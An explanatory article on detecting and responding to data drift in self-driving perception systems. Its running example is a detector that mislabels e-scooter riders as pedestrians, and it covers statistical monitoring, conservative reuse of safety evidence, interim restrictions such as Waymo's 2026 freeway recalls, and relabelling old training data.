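Instead of judging each object, a team can compare all the objects from one month with all those in the training set. It takes the average features of both groups and measures the distance between them. Reis and colleagues apply a distance of this type to single objects:

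$$D = (\mu_{\text{new}} - \mu_{\text{old}})^\top \, \Sigma^{-1} \, (\mu_{\text{new}} - \mu_{\text{old}}),$$

where the two $\mu$ are the feature vectors to compare and $\Sigma$ describes how much features normally vary. The comparison requires no labels, and cars can send the averages instead of pictures.

Averaging makes $D$ insensitive to rare objects. If a fraction $\pi$ of objects is new and the rest are unchanged, the average moves by only $\pi$ times the difference between the new objects and the old ones. $D$ is a squared distance, so it scales with $\pi^2$. If scooter riders make up 6% of objects, $D$ is only 0.36% of the squared distance between riders and everyone else, which may already be small. The first snowfall of the year changes almost every picture and would produce a far larger $D$. Comparing each month with the same month of an earlier year removes some of this seasonal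 effect.

This method is better at finding large changes in frequency, or changes in appearance that affect many objects at once, such as masks on half of all faces. It can't detect a changed rule if the road looks the same as before.

The network's average confidence is even easier to monitor, because each car has to send only one number. But suppose the network gives pedestrians an average confidence of 0.95 and riders 0.90. If riders make up 6% of the two groups combined, they lower the overall average by only 0.003, which a week of rain could easily hide. Confidence also falls for harmless reasons. Li and colleagues found that networks were much less certain about familiar images that contained several things, as images of crowded streets do. A falling average is a reason to look at recordings, but the street may have changed even if the average is stable.

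### When sensors disagree and drivers intervene

A camera alone may never reveal that its network is mistaking scooter riders for pedestrians, but adding radar can. If the network labels something "pedestrian" and the radar measures its speed at 20 km/h, at least one assumption must be wrong. The carmaker can have the car save every case in which a "pedestrian" moves faster than 15 km/h for more than a second. Engineers need to know how fast people run to write this rule, but they don't need to foresee scooters.

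Neither sensor would be enough alone. Ferreira and colleagues note that a simple laser signal cannot distinguish a pedestrian from another moving object, so an emergency brake also needs the camera. Dario and colleagues describe similar checks within a single camera's output, such as boxes of an implausible shape and labels that change from one frame to the next. They warn that such rules are specific to each application and require expert knowledge. The speed rule, for example, misses riders who are waiting at a crossing. It also flags cyclists whom the network has mistaken for pedestrians, and those cases are worth saving too.

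A car can also report the location of a changed road when its camera disagrees with its stored map, for example by finding a cycle lane where the map shows a traffic lane. Comparing sensors adds little expense in a vehicle that already has them, but it cannot detect a change that doesn't affect the quantities being compared. For example, comparing speed measurements would not reveal that pedestrians had started wearing masks, because masks don't make people walk faster.

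Interventions and near misses provide another kind of evidence. A car can record when its driver brakes before the software does, or when it passes someone too closely. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, Waymo uses a separate "critic" model to find poor driving in more than 100 million autonomous miles, then replays these cases in simulation.

Such events can reveal all four kinds of change, including a change in the law. If drivers keep taking over where the software tries to enter a repainted strip, the old label has probably become false. But these events reveal a change only once someone is in a risky situation, and they miss drivers who compensate too early and gently to trigger a recording. Each event also needs an investigation, because late braking or a collision, such as the Waymo taxi's with the delivery robot, can have causes other than outdated data.

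### What the carmaker can learn outside its own fleet

The methods described so far depend on what the cars' own software detects. Public records are independent of that software, so they can reveal scooter riders even if every car labels them "pedestrian". One person could follow most of these records part-time. However, they cannot show what share of the cars' encounters involve scooter riders.

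| Source | Changes it can reveal | Timing of the warning | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle approvals | New car shapes, new classes of vehicle | Before the first sale | Devices that need no approval, and how well a model will sell |
| Sales and registration figures | New car shapes, changed frequencies | Soon after the first sales | Unregistered vehicles, and where and how often people use them |
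| New traffic law | New signs, changed rules, newly permitted vehicles | Before the law takes effect | Uses that spread without a law |
| Road authorities' works | New layouts at known places | Before the work begins | Emergency repairs and unplanned layouts |
| Injury statistics | New road users, changed frequencies | After people have been hurt, often with a delay for publication | Near misses and changes that have not yet hurt anyone |

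The carmaker that finished collecting data in October 2017 would have got its first useful warnings from cities. Santa Monica began a project to count scooters on its pavements in 2018, a sign that the city had already seen enough of them to want a count. Scooter-related hospital admissions rose at about the same time, but the carmaker would have had to wait for somebody to collect and publish the figures.

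Germany allowed e-scooters on public roads on 15 June 2019, including in Hamburg, one of the invented carmaker's cities. A team that had followed the news from American cities in the summer of 2018 would have had about a year to prepare, which is how long the carmaker needs to collect data and release a new version. If the team had waited for public research data instead, it would have had a first benchmark in 2021, two years after e-scooters became legal, and the Gothenburg images in 2026, almost seven years after.

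Outside warnings look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. Segways had been on sale for many years without becoming common, and a team that had collected thousands of pictures of them would have wasted its money. It makes more sense to respond to a warning by having annotators look for the object and count how often it appears on the road.

### How many encounters people need to label

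The most reliable way to count is to draw a random sample of recorded moments and have people label everyone in them. The sample must be drawn from moments rather than from objects the network has found, because those exclude any rider the network missed. Annotators also need a question whose answers aren't limited to the categories in the old label guide, such as "What is this person standing or sitting on?" The sample can then reveal new categories, changed appearances and changed frequencies. To detect a changed rule, annotators also need to know the current law.

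The first calculation concerns the chance of finding a category at all. If its share of encounters is $q$, the probability that $n$ independent random encounters contain none of it is $(1-q)^n$. To find at least one with 95% probability, the team needs

$$(1-q)^n \le 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{3}{q}.$$

At a share of 6%, that is about 50 encounters. At 1 in 10,000, it is about 30,000.

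The team could instead look for a rise in the total number of misses. In the worked example of coverage loss, the miss rate went from 0.119% to 0.232%. Suppose the team accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing the rise. With the old rate $p_0$ and the new rate $p_1$, the usual approximation for a one-sided test gives

$$n = \left( \frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0} \right)^2 \approx 7{,}400.$$

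In a sample of that size, the team would expect about 9 misses at the old rate and 17 at the new one. The approximation is rough for such small counts, but a more exact calculation would hardly change the comparison. The team needs about 150 times as many labelled encounters to notice the extra misses as to find a rider. If an annotator takes a minute per encounter, noticing the extra misses takes more than 120 hours of labelling, compared with less than one hour for finding a rider.

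The gap widens as the category gets rarer. At a share of 0.1%, finding a rider takes about 3,000 encounters. If the detector misses 2% of riders, as in the worked example, the total miss rate rises by about 0.002 percentage points, and detecting that rise would take about 21 million encounters. Halving the share doubles the sample needed to find a rider and roughly quadruples the one needed to detect the rise.

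A carmaker should therefore look for new categories first. A sample of 300 encounters is enough to start. If it contains no scooter riders, the team can be 95% confident that riders make up less than 1% of encounters. If it contains several, the team has reason to collect more and measure the detector's error rate on riders directly. If the detector misses 2% of riders, a sample of 150 riders has a 95% chance of including at least one miss. With riders at 6% of traffic, the team would need about 2,500 random encounters to find that many. That is a third of the 7,400 encounters, and the team also learns which road users the detector misses.

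The test of total misses should come last, but it can reveal a problem that nobody has thought to ask the annotators about, such as a new fabric that makes coats hard to see at night.

All these figures hold only if the encounters are independent, and 50 consecutive frames of one street corner are not independent. The sample has to cover different cars, places, days and hours, in proportion to how much the fleet drives in each.

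### Cars that send nothing and cars that choose what to send

Some cars have no data connection, and some owners refuse to share recordings. Missing these cars can bias the carmaker's measurements if they drive on different streets from the others. Suppose half the fleet sends data and drives mostly in suburbs, where riders make up 2% of encounters, while the other half drives in city centres, where they make up 10%. The true share is 6%, but the carmaker measures 2%, however large its sample. The carmaker can send its own survey cars to the missing districts or look for roadside counts from the city.

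Privacy also limits the sample, because street recordings show faces, number plates and where the car's owner goes. Removing these details can remove evidence of change. If software blurs every face before upload, annotators can still count scooters but may not be able to count masks. Cars can avoid most of this problem by sending totals instead of pictures, provided the totals do not depend on the outdated label. For example, a car could report how many "pedestrians" per thousand moved faster than 15 km/h.

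The hardest limit to notice is that the car's own software selects which data to upload. Abbaspour and colleagues describe the "data flywheel", in which a company flags wrong predictions from the road, has people relabel them, retrains the network and releases it again. They report that by early 2026 Tesla's version had taken in more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving. But if the cars upload only what their software flags as unusual, a flywheel of any size can still miss the scooter riders, because the software confidently labels them as pedestrians.

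Even a filter that recognises new objects can make the count of them misleading. Reis and colleagues built one that saves an image if its features are far from those of every image saved before, then treats that image as normal. They tested it on a stream of traffic-sign pictures in which they had duplicated the dataset, and it saved nothing more after about 53,000 pictures. This worked well for training. When the stream contained each picture eight times, a classifier trained on less than a tenth of the pictures was as accurate as one trained on all of them, while random selections of the same size gave less consistent results. But on the street, such a filter might save the first few dozen scooter riders and discard later ones as repeats. The number of saved riders would then level off while their share of traffic was still growing.

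A carmaker therefore needs two separate uploads, one that the software selects for training and one that it draws at random for counting. The random upload can be small. At 2 megabytes each, 10,000 images take up 20 gigabytes, and a single test vehicle can produce that much raw data in eight seconds.

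## Deciding whether the old safety evidence still holds

Suppose the carmaker's random sample confirms that scooter riders now make up 6% of the road users its cars encounter. Collecting data and releasing a new version will take about a year. Until then, the safety team can leave the function as it is, restrict it, or withdraw it. The team also has to decide whether years of driving without a failure, mostly from before scooter riders were common, still count as evidence that the cars are safe.

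### Four questions about a scooter rider

The team needs to know how often the cars meet a rider, what the system does then, how severe the result can be, and whether another part of the vehicle catches the error. For each kind of error, the answers multiply:

$$\text{risk} = \text{exposure} \times P(\text{error}) \times P(\text{not caught}) \times \text{severity}.$$

Exposure should include only encounters in which an error could matter. Of 100,000 encounters, 6,000 involve riders, but most of these riders are travelling alongside the car or waiting at a light. If one in a hundred crosses the car's path with little warning, 60 encounters are dangerous. With the 2% miss rate assumed earlier, the detector misses about one of these 60 riders and labels the other 59 "pedestrian".

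If the detector labels a rider as a "pedestrian", the car still gives the rider room and brakes for one in its path; only the predicted speed is wrong. If the detector misses the rider, the car takes no such precautions. Abrecht and colleagues similarly note that classifying a person as road is more dangerous than classifying a bus as a truck.

To compare severity, take the rider from the earlier example, who appears 8 metres from the car's path at 20 km/h and reaches it in 1.44 seconds. Suppose the car would reach the same point at that moment, and brakes at 8 m/s². It starts braking after 0.3 seconds if it predicts the rider's speed correctly, but after 0.9 seconds if it expects a walking pace, when the rider is clearly ahead of the predicted position.

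| What the car does | Car travelling at 50 km/h | Car travelling at 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes after 0.3 seconds | Stops about 4 m short | Stops about 5 m short |
| Brakes after 0.9 seconds (rider labelled "pedestrian") | Hits the rider at 31 km/h | Stops just short |
| Does not brake (rider not detected) | Hits the rider at 50 km/h | Hits the rider at 30 km/h |

At 50 km/h, the late-braking collision has a little under 40% of the energy of the one without braking. Each overlooked rider is therefore worse off than a mislabelled one, but there are 59 mislabelled riders for every overlooked one, so in this example the team should correct the predicted speed before improving detection.

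The answer to the last question can change that order. If the planning software takes speed from the radar, the mislabelled rider moves up to the first row of the table and most of the risk disappears. The radar may not save the overlooked rider, because an emergency brake like SMIRK's activates only after the camera confirms a person. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a separate checking channel, used in some vehicles, that can reject the main channel's plan and switch to a fallback. This channel helps only if it does not depend on the same list of detected objects as the main channel.

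The cars can keep operating if the total risk, calculated using the worst plausible value for every unmeasured probability, stays within the limit in the safety case. If the risk is too high, the team looks for a restriction that lowers it enough, and withdraws the function if there is none.

Before withdrawing a function, the team also has to consider what would take its place. A parked robotaxi endangers nobody on the road, though its passengers will travel some other way. An emergency brake only supports a human driver, and switching it off because it brakes late for some riders would remove protection from every pedestrian. The invented carmaker would probably be wrong to withdraw its brake unless needless braking had become dangerous. The team would have much more reason to stop using the same detector if it steered a car without a driver paying attention.

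### The record of driving without failure

A long record without failures is hard to replace. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) considers a requirement that a vehicle cause fewer than one fatal accident per 100 million miles. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the vehicle is a hundred times safer than required still needs about 75 million miles without a fatality to become 95% confident that it meets the requirement.

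Strictly speaking, any change in the traffic invalidates a record of past safe operation. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions of use, according to Salako and colleagues. The reason is statistical, as a test at the Sizewell B nuclear power station illustrates. The operators tested the station's protection software on 5,000 simulated emergencies, and the result supported a claim about real emergencies only if each kind of emergency was as common in the simulations as in reality. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) lists this as the first assumption behind such tests.

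Keeping the whole record would mean treating the car as proven around scooter riders, whom it rarely encountered, but discarding the record would lose good evidence about walkers and cyclists, who have not changed. Salako and colleagues consider the strict rule of discarding it too severe, since a small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does. It is hard to judge how much the old evidence is still worth.

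### A conservative Bayesian answer

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, propose a middle course for a vehicle that stays the same while its surroundings change. Their example is a car that has driven in a city through autumn and winter and now faces spring and summer. Let $X_A$ be its probability of failure per traffic scenario in the old conditions and $X_B$ the probability in the new ones. Both values are unknown, so the method represents the assessor's uncertainty about them with a joint probability distribution, the *prior*.

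Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior, which an assessor can seldom justify. The conservative version asks for only three statements:

$$P(X_A \le \varepsilon) = \theta, \qquad P(X_B \le \varepsilon) = \theta, \qquad P(X_B \le X_A) = \phi.$$

The first two express confidence $\theta$ that the car meets a strict target $\varepsilon$ in each season. The third expresses confidence $\phi$ that the new conditions are no worse than the old. Many priors satisfy all three statements. After $n_A$ old and $n_B$ new scenarios without a failure, the method calculates, for each of these priors, the confidence that $X_B$ is below a required limit $p_r$, and reports the lowest result:

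$$C = \inf_{\text{priors}} \frac{E\left[(1-X_A)^{n_A}(1-X_B)^{n_B}\,\mathbf{1}(X_B \le p_r)\right]}{E\left[(1-X_A)^{n_A}(1-X_B)^{n_B}\right]}.$$

Here $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the numerical example, the target is 1 failure in 10,000 scenarios, the limit is 1 in 1,000, $\theta$ is 0.8 and $\phi$ is 0.9. To support its choice of $\phi$, the paper notes that the share of adverse scenarios falls from 14% in winter to 9% in summer. This makes the "no worse" claim plausible, but 0.9 is still a judgement.

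With 200 new scenarios, the reported confidence rises from 0.844 without old evidence to about 0.899 with 1,000 old scenarios. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues estimate that those 1,000 old scenarios can replace about 120 new ones, or roughly eight old scenarios for each new one. The benefit levels off as old scenarios accumulate, so for a car with a very long record, it takes more old scenarios to replace each new one.

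### Checking the reported confidence

The paper omits the proof of its theorem and cites earlier work for a similar proof. *Proofs of Conservative Confidence Bounds on PFD, Using Claims of Improved Reliability* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) proves the earlier results. For the same three statements, its formula gives a lower figure than the new paper's, and readers can confirm this with the following prior.

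| Prior probability | $X_A$ (old conditions) | $X_B$ (new conditions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0 | just above 0.001 |
| 0.1 | just above 0.001 | the same as $X_A$ |

Both failure probabilities meet the target with probability 0.8, and $X_B$ is no greater than $X_A$ with probability 0.9, so the method has to consider this prior. After 1,000 old and 200 new scenarios without failure, the second row is impossible and the others give

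$$C \le \frac{0.7 \times 0.887}{0.7 \times 0.887 + 0.1 \times 0.819 + 0.1 \times 0.301} \approx 0.847.$$

The reported 0.899 therefore cannot be the lowest confidence that the three statements allow. With no old scenarios, the same prior gives 0.827 instead of 0.844. Either the paper's calculation used an unstated assumption, or its figures are too high. With the lower figures, 1,000 old scenarios raise confidence by only two percentage points.

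More old evidence can even reduce confidence. With the prior in the table and 200 new scenarios, confidence peaks at about 0.858 after roughly 2,200 old scenarios, then falls to 0.755 after 10,000, which is lower than the 0.827 reached with no old evidence. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) explains this effect. A long record without failure makes it very likely that the car was excellent in the old conditions. The case in the third row of the table, where the car was perfect before and is unacceptable now, gains probability faster than the others, and the three statements do not rule it out.

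Their remedy is a stronger belief, that with probability $\phi$ the new situation is no worse than the old one, *whatever* the true value of $X_A$. Confidence then keeps rising as the old record grows, towards a limit of about 0.915 in this example. An engineer might justify the stronger belief after adding an independent safety monitor to a car, because the modified car should fail only where the original would have failed too.

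### Why the method does not fit a new road user

A method that relies on the new conditions being no worse is easier to justify for summer than for the arrival of scooter riders. Salako and colleagues show why a change in the mix of situations can justify believing that conditions are no worse: if each type of situation keeps its own failure probability and the harder types become rarer, the overall probability must fall. The arrival of riders reverses this argument because, by the earlier formula for the error rate on the road, $X_B$ is greater than $X_A$ whenever riders are harder for the car than the average scenario was.

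Suppose the car met the strict target before, with $X_A = 0.0001$. If riders appear in 6% of scenarios and the car fails in 2% of these, $X_B$ is about 0.0013. This exceeds even the looser limit of 0.001, although the car drives the same as before around walkers and cyclists.

An assessor could enter a lower $\phi$, but that would defeat the method's purpose. With $\phi = 0.5$, 1,000 old scenarios and 200 new ones together justify a confidence of at most 0.765, which is less than the 200 new ones would justify alone. The stronger belief from 2022 does not help either, because it also assumes that the change was probably harmless.

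### Counting the old evidence class by class

The method by Bishop and Povyakalo can handle a change for the worse. It sorts encounters into classes and keeps a separate count of failure-free tests for each one. Let $n_i$ be the number of tests in class $i$ and $p_i$ the present share of that class in operation. With confidence $1-\alpha$, the probability of failure per encounter is then at most

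$$q = \max_i \left(\frac{p_i}{n_i}\right) \ln\frac{1}{\alpha},$$

provided the worst class has at least a few tests (three for 95% confidence). The class with the fewest tests for its present share determines the result.

In one example, a system passes 3,000 tests across five classes, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.001 on its probability of failure. Only 6 of the tests belong to the rarest class, which makes up 0.2% of operation. If that class grows to 10.2% of operation, the bound rises to about 0.04, forty times as high, even though no test has failed. Another 300 failure-free tests of that class would have kept the bound near 0.0022.

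For a class with no tests, the method assumes that every encounter fails and adds the class's full share of encounters to the bound. If the carmaker has 3,000 failure-free encounters but none with a rider, its bound rises from 0.001 to about 0.061 once riders make up 6% of encounters. At 0.1% of encounters, the share that triggers a review in the register, the bound would only have doubled to 0.002. Strigini (2025) recommends a fallback limit of this kind, which holds even if the main safety claim is wrong, because it contains the risk early on, when there is little experience.

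The old tests still count as evidence for the old classes, so closing the gap takes less testing than repeating everything. The carmaker needs $3{,}000 \times 0.06 = 180$ encounters with riders, all without failure, to bring the bound back to 0.001.

This calculation assumes that the car still handles walkers and cyclists as well as before. It also requires records that distinguish riders from walkers. If the only record is the car's own label, riders from the past two years are in the "pedestrian" class, which makes the old evidence look broader than it is. People would have to review the recordings, and any riders they found could count towards the 180.

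Salako and Muhammad examine a related weakness in operating records. Many logs note that a safety monitor failed but not whether it intervened needlessly or failed to intervene when it should have. They find that assessors who try to use such logs cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Recorded successes are also ambiguous, because a safe outcome after braking does not prove that the car had to brake. To find out, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, and the result depends on how they model other road users' reactions.

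### Restrictions while the data is out of date

The table lists what the carmaker can do before a retrained detector is ready. Its entries follow from the scooter example and are not measurements.

| Interim measure | Rider labelled "pedestrian" | Rider not detected | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower ODD, such as no automated driving in districts with rental scooters | Prevents the encounter | Prevents the encounter | The function is unavailable where many owners want it |
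| Lower top speed in cities | Gives late braking time to work | Makes the collision less severe | Slower trips, and impatient drivers behind |
| Allowing for 25 km/h in every "pedestrian" | Corrects the prediction | No effect | Braking for people who are only walking along the pavement |
| Treating any moving object without a label as a vulnerable person | No effect | Helps if radar or LiDAR registers the rider | False alarms, with a risk of collisions from behind |
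| Warning to drivers | Helps if the driver is watching | Helps if the driver is watching | Cheap, but drivers forget, and a driverless car has nobody to warn |
| Recall | Brings a restriction or repair to every car | Brings a restriction or repair to every car | Slow if owners have to visit a workshop, and no protection until then |

Changing the speed assumption is the simplest measure, since it means changing only one number. But at 25 km/h, a person standing 3 metres from the lane could be in it in less than half a second, so the car would have to drive very slowly past every busy pavement. A less restrictive rule is to use the speed the radar measures and allow for 25 km/h only where the view is blocked.

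A team can use simulation to find limits on speed, light or weather. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance fitted a decision tree, a set of nested if-then rules, to simulated runs of their self-parking car. One resulting rule permits operation at up to about 44 km/h for certain levels of light and fog. The same method would produce useful limits for scooters only if the simulated streets contained scooter riders.

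A less obvious drawback of restrictions is that a car stops collecting evidence about riders once it no longer meets them. Salako and Muhammad point to earlier work on "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company limits its vehicles' exposure at first and uses each period of safe operation to justify the next, larger stage. The carmaker could lift its restriction in the same way, one district at a time.

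### Waymo's restrictions in 2026

Waymo restricted its driverless taxis several times in 2026 because of construction zones and floods. Construction changes roads that the cars have maps of, although neither construction zones nor floods are a new category like the scooter.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes the construction-zone case. In six events in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The next day, Waymo restricted freeway driving again until it had found and addressed the causes.

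Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the zone, or may have given priority to avoiding other hazards. New training images might fix the first problem but not the second. The restriction protected people in either case, so Waymo did not need to know the cause before imposing it.

It is hard to judge how often Waymo's cars encounter freeway construction zones. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports Waymo's statement that its cars pass construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. At that rate, 13 events in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May are about one in 30,000 passes. But the 10,000 includes city streets, and the errors occurred on freeways, where the rate must have been higher. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026) reports Waymo's claim of 13 times fewer injury-causing collisions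 than human drivers over 170 million autonomous miles, but that overall record also can't show how its cars behave among cones at freeway speed.

Waymo kept its service on city streets, so the restriction was much less disruptive than a full withdrawal would have been. SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026) reported that Bay Area passengers could not take a freeway route to San Francisco airport over a holiday weekend. Freeways and airports were important to Waymo's expansion.

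A narrower ODD worked less well against floods. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit, slowed down and drove into it. The same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high flood risk. A month later, several of its cars met floodwater in Atlanta, and Waymo then suspended its whole service there and in three Texas cities. Restricting cars by place and weather depends on predicting where the hazard will be, and flash floods are hard to predict. Scooters would pose a similar problem if riders left the districts where the rental companies operate.

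NHTSA (2026) recorded the freeway restriction as the interim measure while Waymo developed new software. Waymo began installing the software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. The recall report gives no figures for how well the new version handled construction zones before the restart. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters with construction zones go wrong, a company needs about 30,000 encounters without a failure.

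On 5 November, three driverless Waymos drove into another construction zone in California. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the recurring incursions an "imminent hazard" and banned the company's driverless cars from California's freeways, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides in all its markets but kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it can still gather evidence during the ban. California will lift the ban once Waymo shows the department that its corrections work.

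## Collecting new data, retraining and testing again

Restrictions give the carmaker time to repair the detector. The team has to define the new category and its label rules, collect data, relabel the old data, retrain, test, amend the safety case and release the new version. If it only added a few thousand pictures of scooter riders to the dataset and trained again, some of the old labels would contradict the new ones.

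### Writing the label rule

Public datasets and labelling guides classify the same type of rider differently. In the py123d software documentation, *Waymo Open Dataset* lists only five types of box for that dataset: vehicle, pedestrian, sign, cyclist and unknown. Instructions from Scale AI, a data-labelling company, put people on scooters or skateboards under "pedestrian with object". The same instructions define a "wheeled pedestrian" as someone on a skateboard, a Segway, roller skates or an unmotorised scooter, so a skateboarder fits both classes. *Mixed Signals* (2025) describes a dataset with a class for electric scooters, hoverboards and Segways, but its motorcycle class also covers "scooters and mopeds". A team that merged data from these sources without checking the definitions could give the same type of rider several labels.

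The carmaker needs the category because riders move faster than walkers, so its rule should separate people by how they can move. Version 3.0 of its label guide might define a rider as anyone with a foot on the deck of a powered stand-up device, including someone waiting at a red light. The box should enclose the person and the device. If a parked car hides the person's feet, annotators check earlier and later frames, and if those don't help, they choose "person, device unknown". Several people should label the same few hundred images before the main work starts, as they did for Rasch and Pai in Gothenburg, because a vague rule is easy to correct at that stage.

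### How many riders the test needs

Training pictures can come from almost anywhere, but the test pictures have to represent the riders that cars meet. The carmaker's detector misses 0.1% of the road users it was trained for, and the team wants to show that the new version does as well with riders. The team can use the same calculation as for finding a rare category in a random sample, with misses in place of riders. After $n$ independent encounters without a miss, it can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or about $3/n$.

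A test of 3,000 riders without a miss therefore supports a miss rate below about 0.1%. The 180 encounters from the previous section were enough to restore the bound on failures across all traffic, but they only support a miss rate below about 1.7% for riders.

The driving time needed depends on how often cars meet riders. At two riders an hour, the team needs 1,500 hours of driving, which a survey car driven 2,000 hours a year can complete in nine months. At one rider per 100 hours, the team needs 300,000 hours, which would take the same car 150 years. Ten thousand customer cars, each driven for an hour a day, would take a month. The team can use radar tracks or a random schedule to select which encounters to save, but, as with the sample for counting riders, it must not use the detector.

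The team should also expect a good detector to fail this test. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of detecting all 3,000 riders. To support the same claim, the team needs about 4,750 riders if the detector misses one, and about 6,300 if it misses two. The team has to plan for these larger samples before it sees the result.

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, a paper on safety cases for perception, use a different formula. They add a margin to the measured miss rate $m$,

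$$\sigma = z \sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of test frames and $z$ is 2.58 for 99% confidence. This works for their detector, which missed about 5% of frames. But if a detector misses nothing, $m$ is zero and so is the margin, even after 31 frames. For rare misses, the team should use the exact calculation.

Frames are also a poor unit for counting because, as Salay and colleagues note, a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably miss it in the frames that follow. The 171 scooter riders in the test by Apurv and colleagues came from 12 encounters. Even if the detector had found every rider, 12 independent encounters would have supported only the claim that its miss rate was below 22%.

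### Staged and synthetic riders

The carmaker can hire people to ride scooters on a closed track or simulate riders on a computer. Both methods supply situations that are too rare or dangerous to wait for, such as a rider who comes out from behind a van at dusk. On the track, engineers also know the rider's exact speed and position, and in a simulator the labels cost almost nothing.

Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues, in *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps* (2025), propose using synthetic images to test where a detector is weak and then to fill the gaps in its training data. They recommend mixing synthetic images with real ones, because a network trained only on synthetic images may do worse on the road. The carmaker could follow this advice by generating images of riders in rain or at night, where it has few new recordings.

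Staged and simulated encounters cannot replace the 3,000 real ones. If 20 hired riders each pass the car 150 times, the team has 3,000 passes but only 20 riders, and it chose both the riders and their clothes. A simulator can produce a million different riders, but their clothes, postures and routes still come from its designers' assumptions.

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) write in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that a simulator that is easier than reality hides failures and creates false confidence, while one with unrealistic flaws causes false alarms. Of the 235 studies they reviewed on the difference between simulation and reality, only 61 reported more than one kind of measurement, such as how well the simulated sensor data matched real data and whether the vehicle behaved the same way. They also warn that making a simulation more realistic in one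 respect does not prove that its test verdicts agree with those on the road.

A miss in simulation is therefore more useful to the team than a pass, because it suggests a weakness that engineers can check with a real rider on the track. A pass is weak evidence that the detector works until the team has recreated some real encounters in the simulator and found that the detector fails on the same ones as it did in reality.

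### Relabelling the old pedestrians

Suppose the carmaker's archive contains 90,000 labelled people, the 40,000 from before release and 50,000 from recordings made in 2018 and 2019. Annotators used the old guide throughout, so they labelled about 1,000 scooter riders in the later recordings as "pedestrian". The team now adds 3,000 new pictures of riders labelled "rider" and trains on everything.

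One in four riders in the combined dataset then has the wrong label. The usual training objective trains a network to match its confidence to the frequency of the labels. If the network can't distinguish riders in the old pictures from riders in the new ones, its confidence in "rider" will settle near 75%, however long the team trains it. If it can distinguish them, the result may be worse. For instance, if the new pictures come from a newer camera, the network could learn that upright people are riders when the image has that camera's colours. It would then do well on new test pictures but fail in older cars.

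Objects left unlabelled in the old pictures cause a different error. A detector's training normally treats everything outside the labelled boxes as background, so a network that correctly finds an unlabelled scooter is penalised for a false alarm. The old guide had no label for parked scooters, so every old picture containing one trains the network to ignore them.

The same can happen even when annotators have labelled the object. In the public dataset nuScenes, they drew 395 boxes for "personal mobility" and 208,240 for adult pedestrians, according to the *data card nuScenes*. But *nuScenes* (2020), the paper that introduced the dataset, assigns this category to "void" in the detection task, along with wheelchairs and pushchairs. A developer who trains only on the task's official categories gives the network no boxes for these people.

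Checking all 90,000 people at a minute each would take 1,500 hours. The team can shorten this as follows:

1. Train a draft classifier on the new pictures of riders and pedestrians.
2. Run it on every old "pedestrian" box, enlarged so that a scooter would fit inside, and sort the boxes by how much they resemble a rider.
3. Have annotators check the top 5,000. They change the label where necessary and redraw the box to include the scooter.
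4. Have them check a random 3,000 of the remaining 85,000.

If the random sample contains no riders, the share still mislabelled is below 0.1% by the $3/n$ rule, or at most about 85 people. If it contains several, the annotators continue down the list. The team also has to search separately for riders and parked scooters that have no box. If nobody can tell what part of an old image shows, the team can exclude that part from training and keep the rest.

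Shoeb and colleagues search an archive another way, with software that looks for objects that resemble an example picture or match a word such as "e-scooter". Searching by picture assigned the right category about 80% of the time on one set of road recordings and 63% on another, while searching by word did so 68% and 65% of the time. They searched only objects that their out-of-distribution detector had flagged. The carmaker would have to search its pedestrian boxes instead, because its riders were not flagged.

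The team should relabel the old test set in the same way. Otherwise, the scoring software will count an error whenever the new detector correctly classifies an old "pedestrian" as a rider. The team should also keep the original labels under their version number, so that it can reproduce the results in the first safety case.

### Adding a category without full retraining

Retraining the whole network can change its predictions for every kind of object. In 2025 Shoeb and colleagues published a method that leaves the old network unchanged and adds a small part for each new category. They designed it partly for products whose certification limits changes to the model. Their network assigns a category to every pixel instead of drawing boxes around objects as a detector does, but new categories cause the same problem for both.

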